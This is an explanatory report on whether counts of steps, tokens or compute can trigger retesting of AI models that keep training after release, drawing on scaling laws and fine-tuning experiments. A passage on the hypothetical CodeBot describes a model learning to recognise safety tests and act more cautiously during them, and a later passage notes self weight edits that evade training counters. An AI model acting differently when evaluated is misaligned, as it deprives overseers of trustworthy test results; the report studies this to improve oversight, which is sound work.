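# Fine-tuning compute and update counts as triggers for retesting AI models that keep training

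## Training after release, and three ways to count it

Before releasing a large AI model, developers commonly test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some developers keep training their models after release, and each round of training takes the model a little further from the version they tested. Full testing after every small change would cost too much, so one proposal is to count the training done since the last test and test again when the count passes a fixed limit. The count could be of training steps, text or computing power. Such limits protect people only if the count tracks changes in what the model can do, and it is far from obvious that it does.

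### From training to release

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. Text goes into the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To train the model, the developer runs a batch of examples through it, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, works out which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error, and moves the weights slightly that way. Each such adjustment is called a gradient step. It takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which engineers count in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

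The base run, the large training run that produces the model, consists of a great many such steps over billions or trillions of examples. It lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training of the model after the base run, usually on far less data, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the model on its own attempts at a task, scoring each with a reward so that the model becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempt that score highly. The same review finds that since January 2025 gains in ability have come increasingly from this later training, and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from making models larger.

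Fine-tuning can leave a model's original weights unchanged. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the originals stay fixed. For a matrix W of original weights, the developer trains two thin matrices, A and B, and runs the model with W + BA in place of W. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, W can be 12,288 numbers on a side, or about 151 million numbers in total. With a rank of 4 (the shorter side of A and B), A and B together hold about 98,000. A whole adapter for GPT-3 came to 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model, so a company can keep a hundred specialised versions in little more storage than one needs.

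When training ends, the developer freezes the weights, tests the model and releases it. The test results apply to the model people use because it has the same weights the developer tested.

### When the weights keep moving

In continual training, the developer keeps updating the model's weights while people use it. Weights are the numbers inside the model, so changing them can affect any answer it gives. A stored memory or a retrieved document only adds text to the model's input, and someone can delete that text.

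In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that keeps training after release. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and has only a limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Six months later, it has learned exploitation techniques from security researchers with honest reasons to discuss them. It also refuses less often, because most people who push back on a refusal turn out to be legitimate. It may have learned to recognise safety tests and behave more cautiously during them. These changes happen without anyone attacking the model. Barez concludes that an evaluation of such a model has a half-life,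 becoming less reliable as the model keeps training.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the half-life is not based on any measurement. Barez also grants that continual training at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models and might be some way off. Still, the structural point seems right. Benchmark reports, red-team reviews (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), integration tests and outside sign-offs all expire when the model is updated, because each applies to one particular set of weights. For that reason *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating compressed models, identifies "loss of certification", rather than chip time, as the main drawback of learning after release.

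Barez makes four suggestions but acknowledges that none is mature. Regulators could require detailed logs of what a model learned in use. Designers could separate the parts of a model that carry safety behaviour from the parts that learn. Certification could become continuous, with regulators watching in real time. Finally, a drift bound could require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that testers examined. Exceeding that distance would trigger a new evaluation.

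A drift bound needs a measure of how much the model has changed, and the simplest measure compares behaviour. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, defines drift between version t and version t+1 as the probability that the two handle a request differently, for instance because the newer one answers where the older one declined. The operator estimates it on a fixed set of requests, so if the two versions handle 12 of 1,000 differently, drift is 1.2 per cent. But the statistic stays at zero if both versions answer and the new answer is much more competent, which is the change that matters for dangerous ability. *RADE* therefore also scores correctness separately.

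A second approach measures distance in the weights. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region around the tested weights in which every setting provably keeps a chosen property. If an update lands outside the region, they move it back in. They tried this on small image-recognition tasks, hate-speech classification and adaptation to several languages. The property they chose was accuracy on earlier tasks, so their guarantee covers only the loss of old abilities. Ruling out a new ability would require a test for it, written in advance.

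How much checking a developer can do depends on the setting. In the 2025 conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan asked how many models there will be, how often they will update and how large the updates will be, because the answers determine which methods are feasible. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That is 720,000 updates a day, and no institute could assess even a thousandth of them with human experts. In another scenario, half the world's adults have a personal assistant that learns about their lives. By contrast, a developer with a single model updated four times a year can test each version in full.

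Chan thinks current evaluations are too expensive to run continually. The model may also adapt to the tests if they feed back into its training. Cheaper tools exist, such as classifiers that screen outputs during use, but nobody had yet applied them to continual training, and Chan expected them to be insufficient alone. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, likewise call testing after each update infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. Models will therefore go through periods of untested training between full assessments, and someone has to decide how long those periods may last.

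### Triggers and the safety margin

A reassessment trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a developer to test a model again. Some developers' safety policies already include triggers, including ones based on effective compute, which is the training compute a baseline model would have needed to reach the same test performance. The case for any such trigger depends on a safety margin.

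Suppose a policy sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, at 60 per cent on some test. The model scores 35 per cent at release, which leaves a margin of 25 points. If g(n) is the number of points gained after an amount n of further training, the developer can leave the model untested as long as g(n) stays below 25. A trigger set at n* is sound if g(n*) is far enough below 25 to cover error in the release score and, if training continues during the retest, any gains made in that time. A full assessment takes weeks because it involves experts and careful elicitation (efforts to draw out the model's best performance). A light evaluation, a short automated test, can run more often and so shorten the stretch of training between tests.

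Occasional retesting is therefore defensible in principle. In practice, the developer has to judge when the margin has been used up without measuring ability, because measuring it is expensive and the trigger exists to limit how often developers do it. Using n is appealing because anyone running a training job can count it.

All this assumes that g is reasonably smooth, so that a little training changes the model only a little. Pacchiardi and colleagues question the same assumption in forecasts of how a learning system will behave. They point out that repeated weight updates could behave like a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. They raise this as a possibility for evaluators to investigate and have not shown it for any deployed model.

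A trigger also needs to lead to some action. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems that learn to predict physical environments, lists some options: freeze learning, return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), narrow what the system may do, or require human review. Freezing matters most for the margin argument because it stops n from growing during testing.

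### Steps, tokens and compute

The step counter counts gradient steps, the updates made to the weights since the last assessment, which training software already logs. The count depends on the batch size, which the developer chooses. The number of steps is the number of examples divided by the batch size, so 32,000 examples make 16,000 steps in batches of 2 but only 1,600 in batches of 20. Both are ordinary choices. *PLoRA* (2025), a paper on training many adapters at once, searches batch sizes from 1 to 32, and learning rates (which set how far each step moves the weights) across a twentyfold range. A developer using large batches could easily stay under a limit written only in steps without meaning to.

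The token counter adds up the tokens in every training batch, counting repeat passes over the same data each time, so the total doesn't depend on batch size. Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide which tokens to count. If a model makes 16 attempts of 2,000 tokens at each of 1,000 problems, it produces 32 million tokens to train on, though the developer supplied only the problems and 16,000 scores. Training on 32 million tokens of new chemistry papers would add the same amount to the count.

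The compute counter measures training in FLOPs. The developer calculates the total from logs of the hardware used and for how long, or estimates it from the size of the job. A common rule of thumb for training all the weights is six operations per weight per token, two to run the model forward and four to calculate the adjustments to the weights. The table applies this rule to 32,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each.

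| Training job | Steps | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights, batches of 2 | 16,000 | 32 million | 5.2 × 10^18 |
| 27 billion weights, batches of 20 | 1,600 | 32 million | 5.2 × 10^18 |
| 27 billion weights, batches of 20, three passes over the data | 4,800 | 96 million | 1.6 × 10^19 |
| 270 billion weights, batches of 20 | 1,600 | 32 million | 5.2 × 10^19 |

Compute grows with the size of the model even when the training data is identical, so a fixed FLOP limit would trigger retesting sooner for a large model than for a small one. Setting the limit as a fraction of the base run's compute would be one way to avoid this. Compute also measures the work done in training and gives little idea of how much of the model changed. Using adapters, Hu and colleagues trained up to 10,000 times fewer weights on GPT-3 than full fine-tuning would, yet each chip processed only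 about a third more tokens per second (43.1 against 32.5), because the frozen weights still had to run.

Whichever unit a developer picks, it has to decide whether to count discarded training runs and the compute spent generating attempts in reinforcement learning, and whether a hundred customers' adapters share one total or have one each. None of the counts increases when the developer changes only the software around the model. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators cover memory and tool settings because these can change behaviour while the weights stay the same.

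### Three things an update can do

Whether a count can work as a trigger for retesting depends on what the training does to the model. An update can bring out a latent capability, one already in the weights that ordinary use or testing does not elicit. It can also teach the model something new, or change its behaviour, such as what it refuses to do, while leaving its abilities much the same. A real update may well combine these effects, but each relates differently to the amount of training.

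Counting training works worst when the capability is already latent in the model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and its graded answers to maths problems, with gradients and all training software switched off. The model wrote new values directly, so a counter of steps or training tokens would have stayed at zero. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 problems it had not seen. On one of them, the unedited model had repeated a single sentence 549 times until it hit the length limit, while the edited model gave an answer.

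Their repair experiment is better evidence that the ability was there already. They overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with noise, which left the copy able to solve almost nothing. They then used the undamaged model to repair the copy with text-only maths problems, and the copy recovered 83 per cent of the original accuracy on image tasks. The copy cannot have learned to read images from maths text, so that skill must have remained intact in the other weights.

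The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes three limits on the results: they come from one model family, only two of the eight reported sessions brought significant gains, and they had not been independently replicated. It also describes an earlier case in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and that edit fixed a known bug, which again suggests that it unblocked an existing ability rather than adding a new one.

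Counters have their best chance of working when training teaches a model something new, because the new knowledge must come from the data or the reward. On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research published a method that moves what a model picks up during use into its weights in scheduled offline phases. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that in tests the model learned to translate into a series of languages that were new to it, with almost no loss on the earlier ones. A model cannot learn a language without any text, so for new knowledge the token count sets a loose upper limit on the gain. It doesn't show whether the model learned Icelandic or virology.

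Latent and new capabilities also differ in which test should have caught them. If careful elicitation at release would have found the ability, the release test underestimated the model, and the margin was always smaller than it looked. Better testing at release would have fixed this, but retesting sooner would not. If later training added the ability, only a retest can find it.

Behaviour can shift with little or no change in ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). In one of their examples, a developer that rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style ended up with a model that mentioned goblins much more often. More seriously, even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The model would still score 35 per cent on the dangerous-capability test, as it did at release, and appear to have its full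 25-point margin. A retest of capability alone would therefore pass it, even though it would give dangerous information to more of the people who ask for it.

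## What scaling theory says about extra training and capability

The hope that the amount of training could indicate a model's capability comes from base training runs, whose results are surprisingly predictable. Researchers can train a set of small models, fit a curve to the results and forecast fairly well how a much larger model will perform. This is the best theoretical support for using training counts, but it is a weaker guide to training after release, when the model no longer grows and the developer chooses new data for a particular purpose.

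### The power law for base runs

During a base run, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3, and raising that probability to one in five lowers the loss to 1.6.

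Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights on web text. When they divided the compute well between the size of the model and the length of training, the loss followed a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. Because the exponent is small, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by only 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a cut of 3.4 per cent. Ten times the compute cuts it by 11 per cent. The pattern held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign of deviation at the top of the range.

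No model can predict text perfectly, so later versions of the law add a floor to the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, uses L = L∞ + a × C^(−α), where L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute goes into training. It treats the law as "a local empirical model" because the exponent varies between settings. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still found approximate power laws when it fitted standard language models as a reference.

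The law assumes that the developer uses compute efficiently, and researchers at first disagreed about how to do that. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so extra compute can go to more weights, more tokens or both. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of it to enlarge the model, so that a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.5 times the weights and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier work's use of the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they could have been.

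To check their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, but with 70 billion weights instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla was clearly better across a large range of tests. Two runs with about the same FLOP count therefore produced models of different ability, which makes it hard to infer capability from FLOP count even for base runs, the case that suits the count best.

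Their fitted formula also helps with training after release:

L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, a / N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and b / D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A released model's size N is fixed, so more training can shrink only b / D^β, and the loss levels off at E + a / N^α. Each extra FLOP therefore lowers the loss less than it would in a new, larger base run.

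Step counts need correcting for batch size even in a base training run. Kaplan and colleagues fitted learning curves in terms of steps, but their formula uses the number of steps the run would have needed with very large batches rather than the number it took.

### What the curve leaves out

The power law relates compute spent on one kind of text to loss on the same kind of text. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on other text, including books and Wikipedia, and found that loss there improved roughly in line with loss on the web text. But they were testing a base model on new text. Fine-tuning changes the text the model trains on, so training on 1,000 worked chemistry problems is not equivalent to training on slightly more web text.

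Loss is also an average over the whole test sample. If one token in 100,000 concerns virology and a model halves its loss on those tokens, the average falls by about 0.0005 per cent. No one would notice that drop, although the change in virology might be what a safety test is meant to detect.

A test score can rise steeply while loss falls smoothly. Suppose each task on a test has ten steps, and one wrong step spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 0.9^10 of the tasks, or about 35 per cent. At 95 per cent per step, it completes about 60 per cent. These were the release score and the capability threshold in the earlier example of a safety margin, so an improvement of five points per step would use up the whole margin. The power law doesn't rule this out, because it describes only loss.

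### Effective compute

Another weakness of FLOP counts is that training methods improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual picture, in which a better method shifts the curve of capability against training compute to the left, so that a model reaches the same capability with less compute. Effective compute quantifies this shift.

To calculate it, a developer first picks a baseline family, a set of models built in the same way that differ only in how much compute went into them. The developer tests several of these and fits a curve P = f(C), where P is the score and C is the training compute. If f always rises, it has an inverse, f⁻¹, which converts a score back into compute. Any model that scores P then has an effective compute of f⁻¹(P), however its developer trained it. For an older model that scores P₁ and a newer one that scores P₂, the ratio is

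K = f⁻¹(P₂) / f⁻¹(P₁)

Suppose the baseline family gains 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a model's score rises from 35 per cent at release to 44 per cent after some months of updates. Then K = 10^(9/15), or about 4.0, whether the updates used a billion FLOP or a billion billion.

One trigger for fuller testing in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a performance gain "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K", with K set at 4. The company planned to track this gain during base training, on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It called the concept fairly new and said measuring it was an open research question.

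Effective compute is therefore a test score converted into units of compute. FLOP enters the calculation only through the baseline models, which the developer trained earlier. A trigger at K = 4 fires when a model's test performance improves enough, whereas a limit of 10^23 FLOP since the last assessment fires once training has used that much compute. An effective-compute trigger can catch a change that involved no training, such as the direct weight edits by Fan and colleagues, but only if the developer runs the test. It saves money by replacing a full assessment with a light evaluation, while a counter needs no evaluation.

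The literature makes this less clear by using the phrase for inputs too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of effective training compute from base runs at over ten times a year, a figure that combines growth in physical compute with gains in algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster can give a figure like that before anyone has tested the next model, but the efficiency part still comes from comparing how earlier models performed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it from pairs of models by measuring how much less compute a later model needed to match an earlier one, and how much more capable models became on the same compute. It had too few starting models, over too narrow a range of compute, to show whether the gain depends on scale.

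*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single multiplier with one that varies with the amount of compute, because some methods help large models more than small ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, gives the example of an innovation that reduces the compute needed by a factor of two at 10^5 weights and a factor of ten at 10^15. It also notes that effective compute does not separate reaching old abilities with less compute from progress at the frontier, though it still treats the concept as useful enough to build on.

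K also depends heavily on how steep the baseline curve is. In the example, nine points gave K = 4 because the baseline gained 15 points per tenfold increase. The same nine points would give K = 2 if the baseline gained 30 points per tenfold increase, and K = 63 if it gained five. Measurement error also affects K. With the original slope, an uncertainty of three points either side of 44 puts K anywhere from 2.5 to 6.3.

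Averaging over subjects can also hide a jump in one of them. If a test is an equal mix of five subjects and the model gains 20 points in only one of them, the average rises by four points and K is only about 1.8. A developer worried about that subject would need a separate K for it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had already applied the same inversion to changes made after the base run, such as fine-tuning, access to tools, better prompts and software that organises a model's work. They called these changes post-training enhancements. If a model trained with compute C scores P* with an enhancement, and a model of the same family would need compute C′ to score P* without it, the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

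The estimates come from published results, with no new experiments. Most are lower bounds, taken from cases where a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one. Toolformer, for instance, is a model of about six billion weights fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning took 2,000 gradient steps, about 260 million tokens and 10^19 FLOP, compared with 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train the base model. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

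Where the researchers had a few baseline scores, they fitted a curve instead. One study compared two ways of training a verifier, a model that rates proposed solutions to maths problems, and found that the better way raised the score by eight points. In the same study, using 200 times the base compute raised the score by 20 points, so the eight-point gain was equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about eight, times the compute.

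| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost, as a share of the base run |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts and maths, none on translation | about 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | about 13 on answering questions | about 0.01% |
| Training a verifier to rank 100 attempts | over 26 on maths problems | about 0.05% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked coding puzzles | over 22 on coding | about 0.04% |
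| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on hard maths | about 10% |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 130 on a few language tests, none on many | about 0.3% |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | 0 |

Davidson and colleagues report that larger gains tend to require more compute in training or in use. For a compute trigger, though, the variation around this trend matters more than the trend itself. Relative to its base run, the web-browser fine-tuning used a thousandth as much compute as the training on scientific papers, yet it produced a larger gain on its own test than the papers did on general science. Step-by-step prompting requires no training. A limit low enough to catch the browser fine-tuning, at 0.01 per cent of the base run's compute, would also trigger retests after much routine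 maintenance.

Their figures need discounting, and they give most of the reasons themselves. Researchers tend to publish comparisons that make their method look good. A large gain can also mean that extra training compute barely raises scores on that test, so matching even a small improvement would take an enormous amount of it. A fitted curve for the model trained on scientific papers gave a gain of 1,700 on one hard maths test, and 1.2 million once the model could also vote among many attempts, which they considered implausible. InstructGPT's gain was above 3,900 on ratings by human judges, which its developers had trained it to improve.

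The estimated gain from step-by-step prompting depends heavily on the baseline models. The gain of nine came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had trained on too few tokens for its size, so scaling up looked less useful than it should have. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with models that were probably better balanced, seven of eight tests gave gains between 1.2 and 2. The eighth gave 0.05, which is meaningless because the larger baseline model scored worse than the smaller one, so f had no usable inverse. The tasks were also less mathematical, which accounts for some of the drop.

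Later estimates are no firmer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements add a further factor of three a year, and notes that nearly all the enhancements studied date from 2022 and 2023. A model that improved at that pace would pass K = 4 after about 15 months without a new base run. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up motivated by work at SaferAI, concluded that the data were insufficient to project the gains forward. It found problems with the metric and with its own notion of an "average task", and recommended measuring performance directly on tests of dangerous capabilities.

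Other researchers have turned to controlled experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes adding algorithmic improvements to a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million weights, and measuring how much extra compute the unmodified version would need to reach the same loss. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. Both concern the design of base runs, but this distinction would also matter for updates, since a developer who tries an update on a small copy could miss a gain that appears only in the full model. Davidson and colleagues saw something similar when small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

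The order of magnitude of the compute estimates still holds after this discounting. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the base run's compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. These estimates rest on token counts, not on the shaky inversion of f. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the expert review, concludes that people with few resources can make these improvements too. A developer's count of its own training would miss any changes others make to a model whose weights they can download. Davidson and colleagues advised treating any measured dangerous ability as a lower bound and leaving a buffer above it.

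### A small update against the base run

For example, a base run might train a model with 10^11 weights on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. If the model is dense, meaning that it uses every weight to process every token, the rule of six FLOP per weight per token gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, for the base run. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the calculation should count only the active ones.

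If the developer fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, in five passes, the training covers five million tokens and uses 3 × 10^18 FLOP, about one three-millionth of the base run's compute. Another developer might train the model on a billion tokens every day for a year.

| Training | Tokens | FLOP | Compared with the base run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 | 100% |
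| One small update | 5 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^18 | one three-millionth |
| A billion tokens a day for a year | 3.65 × 10^11 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2.4% |
| Extra training needed to quadruple total compute | 4.5 × 10^13 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 300% |

Quadrupling the total FLOP would take nine million of the small updates, or 123 years at a billion tokens a day. A rule that called for retesting when total FLOP reached four times the base run would in practice never fire for this model, so it is not equivalent to a trigger of four times effective compute.

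If the power law did apply to these updates, the mistake would be harmless. On Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, 2.4 per cent more compute lowers the loss by about 0.1 per cent. The true figure would be lower still, because this model has already seen 150 tokens per weight, and by that point the penalty for limited data has shrunk a good deal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per weight, but developers deliberately go far past that to get a small model that is cheap to run.

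The fine-tuning results point the other way. A job at Toolformer's 0.1 per cent would be 9 × 10^21 FLOP for this model, or fifteen days of the daily stream, and jobs of that relative size improved results on some tests as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold would. One reason is probably that the developer chooses fine-tuning data for the skill in question. Suppose one base-run token in a million, or 15 million tokens in all, was relevant to some narrow skill. A small update that adds five million tokens on that skill, one million of them distinct, gives the model a third more practice, even though the update is a tiny fraction of the whole base run. Training logs don't record an update's size relative to the relevant part of the base run, because somebody would first have to decide which tokens were relevant.

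### Reinforcement learning

The FLOP rule undercounts the compute used in reinforcement learning because the model has to write its attempts before it can train on them. Writing a token adds two FLOP per weight to the usual six for training on it, so a count based only on training tokens misses a quarter of the compute. If the developer throws away half the attempts, the compute rises to ten FLOP per weight for each token trained on, and the count misses 40 per cent. When all the attempts at a problem earn the same reward, the model has no better attempt to learn from, so the usual method produces no update for that problem and the compute used on it teaches the model nothing.

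The share of compute used for this kind of training grew quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, 3.75 per cent of the compute in its base run. It also reports that reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, with a similar rise between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. For the model in the table, 3.75 per cent would be about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or a year and a half of the daily stream. Ten times that would still add only 37.5 per cent to the base run's compute.

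Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires an assumption about how busy the chips were. For Orca, a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's explanations, Davidson and colleagues assumed that the chips ran at half their top speed and got 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, close to the 1.9 × 10^21 they got from counting tokens. The conversion is more prone to error for reinforcement learning, because some chips generate the model's attempts while others train it, and either group may have to wait for the other.

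Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours finding out how performance depends on this compute. They trained a model of eight billion weights on maths problems whose answers a program could check. Every 100 steps they gave it 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. A power law fitted the results poorly, and an S-shaped curve fitted them well:

R = R₀ + (Rmax − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

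R is the share of attempts that succeed after C chip-hours, R₀ is the share at the start, and Rmax is the ceiling that R approaches with training. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises.

B was about 2 for their best recipe. With that value, training to a quarter of Cmid produces 6 per cent of the total gain, half of Cmid 20 per cent, Cmid 50 per cent and twice Cmid 80 per cent. The same number of FLOP can therefore produce a small gain or a large one, depending on where the model is on the curve.

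Suppose that scores on a dangerous-capability test followed the same curve and that reinforcement learning could raise the model's score from 35 to a ceiling of 75. At half of Cmid the score would be 43, leaving about two-thirds of the 25-point safety margin. At 1.3 times Cmid the score would be 60 and the margin would be gone. A developer who extrapolated in a straight line from the slow start would set the trigger too late.

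The curve is predictable, so a counter can be of some use. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and closely forecast the next 50,000. A developer could in principle convert chip-hours into an expected score and test again before that score came near the threshold. But the developer would need test scores from early in the run to fit the curve, and the fit holds for a given model and set of training data. Changing the recipe can move the ceiling, and a counter would not register that change. In one comparison, storing the numbers in the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model using the same recipe passed the small one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

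The curve also describes performance on the kind of problems the model trained on. Khatri and colleagues drew their held-back problems from the same collection as the training set and left open how far the gains generalise. In runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stalled while scores on the held-back problems kept rising. When they trained one model on both maths and code, performance on each followed a predictable curve, but they needed a separate test for each subject to plot it.

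## Experiments where a small update changed capability a lot

The predictable curves in the last section came from long runs on one kind of data. Since 2025, several teams have raised test scores by 20 or even 40 percentage points with updates far smaller than the fine-tuning jobs that Davidson and colleagues catalogued. Most of this work used competition mathematics, because a program can check the answers, and none of it measured a dangerous ability. It is relevant to compute and update counts because it shows how little training a large gain can take, and the control runs help explain why.

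### A thousand worked problems

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a publicly available model with 32 billion weights. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each, and selected 1,000 of the results, totaling 4.7 million tokens. Five passes over this data in batches of 16 took 315 gradient steps and 26 minutes on 16 chips.

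The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems for strong secondary-school students. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps. The original model solved 8 problems (26.7 per cent) and the fine-tuned model solved 15 (50.0 per cent). Fine-tuning also raised the score on 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics from 49.0 to 56.6 per cent.

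At six FLOP per weight per token, the whole update took 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (2.35 × 10^7), or 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Muennighoff and colleagues say the base run used trillions of tokens. If it used just one trillion, the update is 0.0024 per cent of the base run, about a quarter of the share for the web-browser fine-tuning in the last section. Chip time gives a higher estimate. The chips can do about 10^15 FLOP a second, so seven chip-hours at half speed come to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly three times the estimate from tokens.

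The developer in the earlier example, who trains on a billion tokens a day, would get through 23.5 million tokens in 34 minutes. A token limit low enough to catch this update would require that developer to retest more than 40 times a day.

The control runs are even more awkward for a counter:

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 26.7 |
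| Chosen only for variety of subject | 1,000 | 26.7 |
| Final selection, with each example cut off at 4,096 tokens | 1,000 | 30.0 |
| Chosen at random | 1,000 | 36.7 |
| Final selection | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| Same questions, with reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 model | 1,000 | 56.7 |
| Whole collection | 59,029 | 53.3 |

The thousand-example runs all used the same batch size and number of passes, so each took 315 steps, yet their gains ranged from nothing to 30 points. Training on the whole collection took 394 chip-hours, compared with 7 for the final selection, and the resulting model solved one more problem out of 30. That difference means little, since its 95 per cent interval goes from −13 to +20 points. The final selection's lead over the set chosen for variety is more certain, with an interval of 10 to 40 points.

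In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 problems, filtered from a pool of tens of millions and paired with solutions that explained and checked every step. The AIME score rose from 16.5 to 57.1 per cent, and the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 79.4 to 94.8 per cent. They capped each example at 16,384 tokens, so one pass over the data took at most 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and twenty passes would have taken at most about 5 × 10^19.

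They then trained the original model on 100,000 problems from a public collection instead. Its AIME score fell to 6.5 per cent, and its average over ten tests fell from 49.9 to 32.3. With the same batch size and number of passes, this run would take 122 times as many steps as the run that improved the model. In further runs, they used 500 problems each time. Training on the best-written solutions rather than the worst raised the AIME score by about 15 points, and training on hard problems rather than easy ones raised it by 16.

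The two teams reported different starting scores for identical weights, 26.7 and 16.5 per cent. This is probably because Muennighoff and colleagues scored the model's most probable answer, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts generated with some randomness. A ten-point difference from the scoring method would take up two-fifths of a 25-point safety margin before any further training.

### What longer thinking added

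Both teams trained the model to write out long reasoning before it answers. That reasoning uses extra computation during the test, so some of the gain could come from the computation rather than from the new weights.

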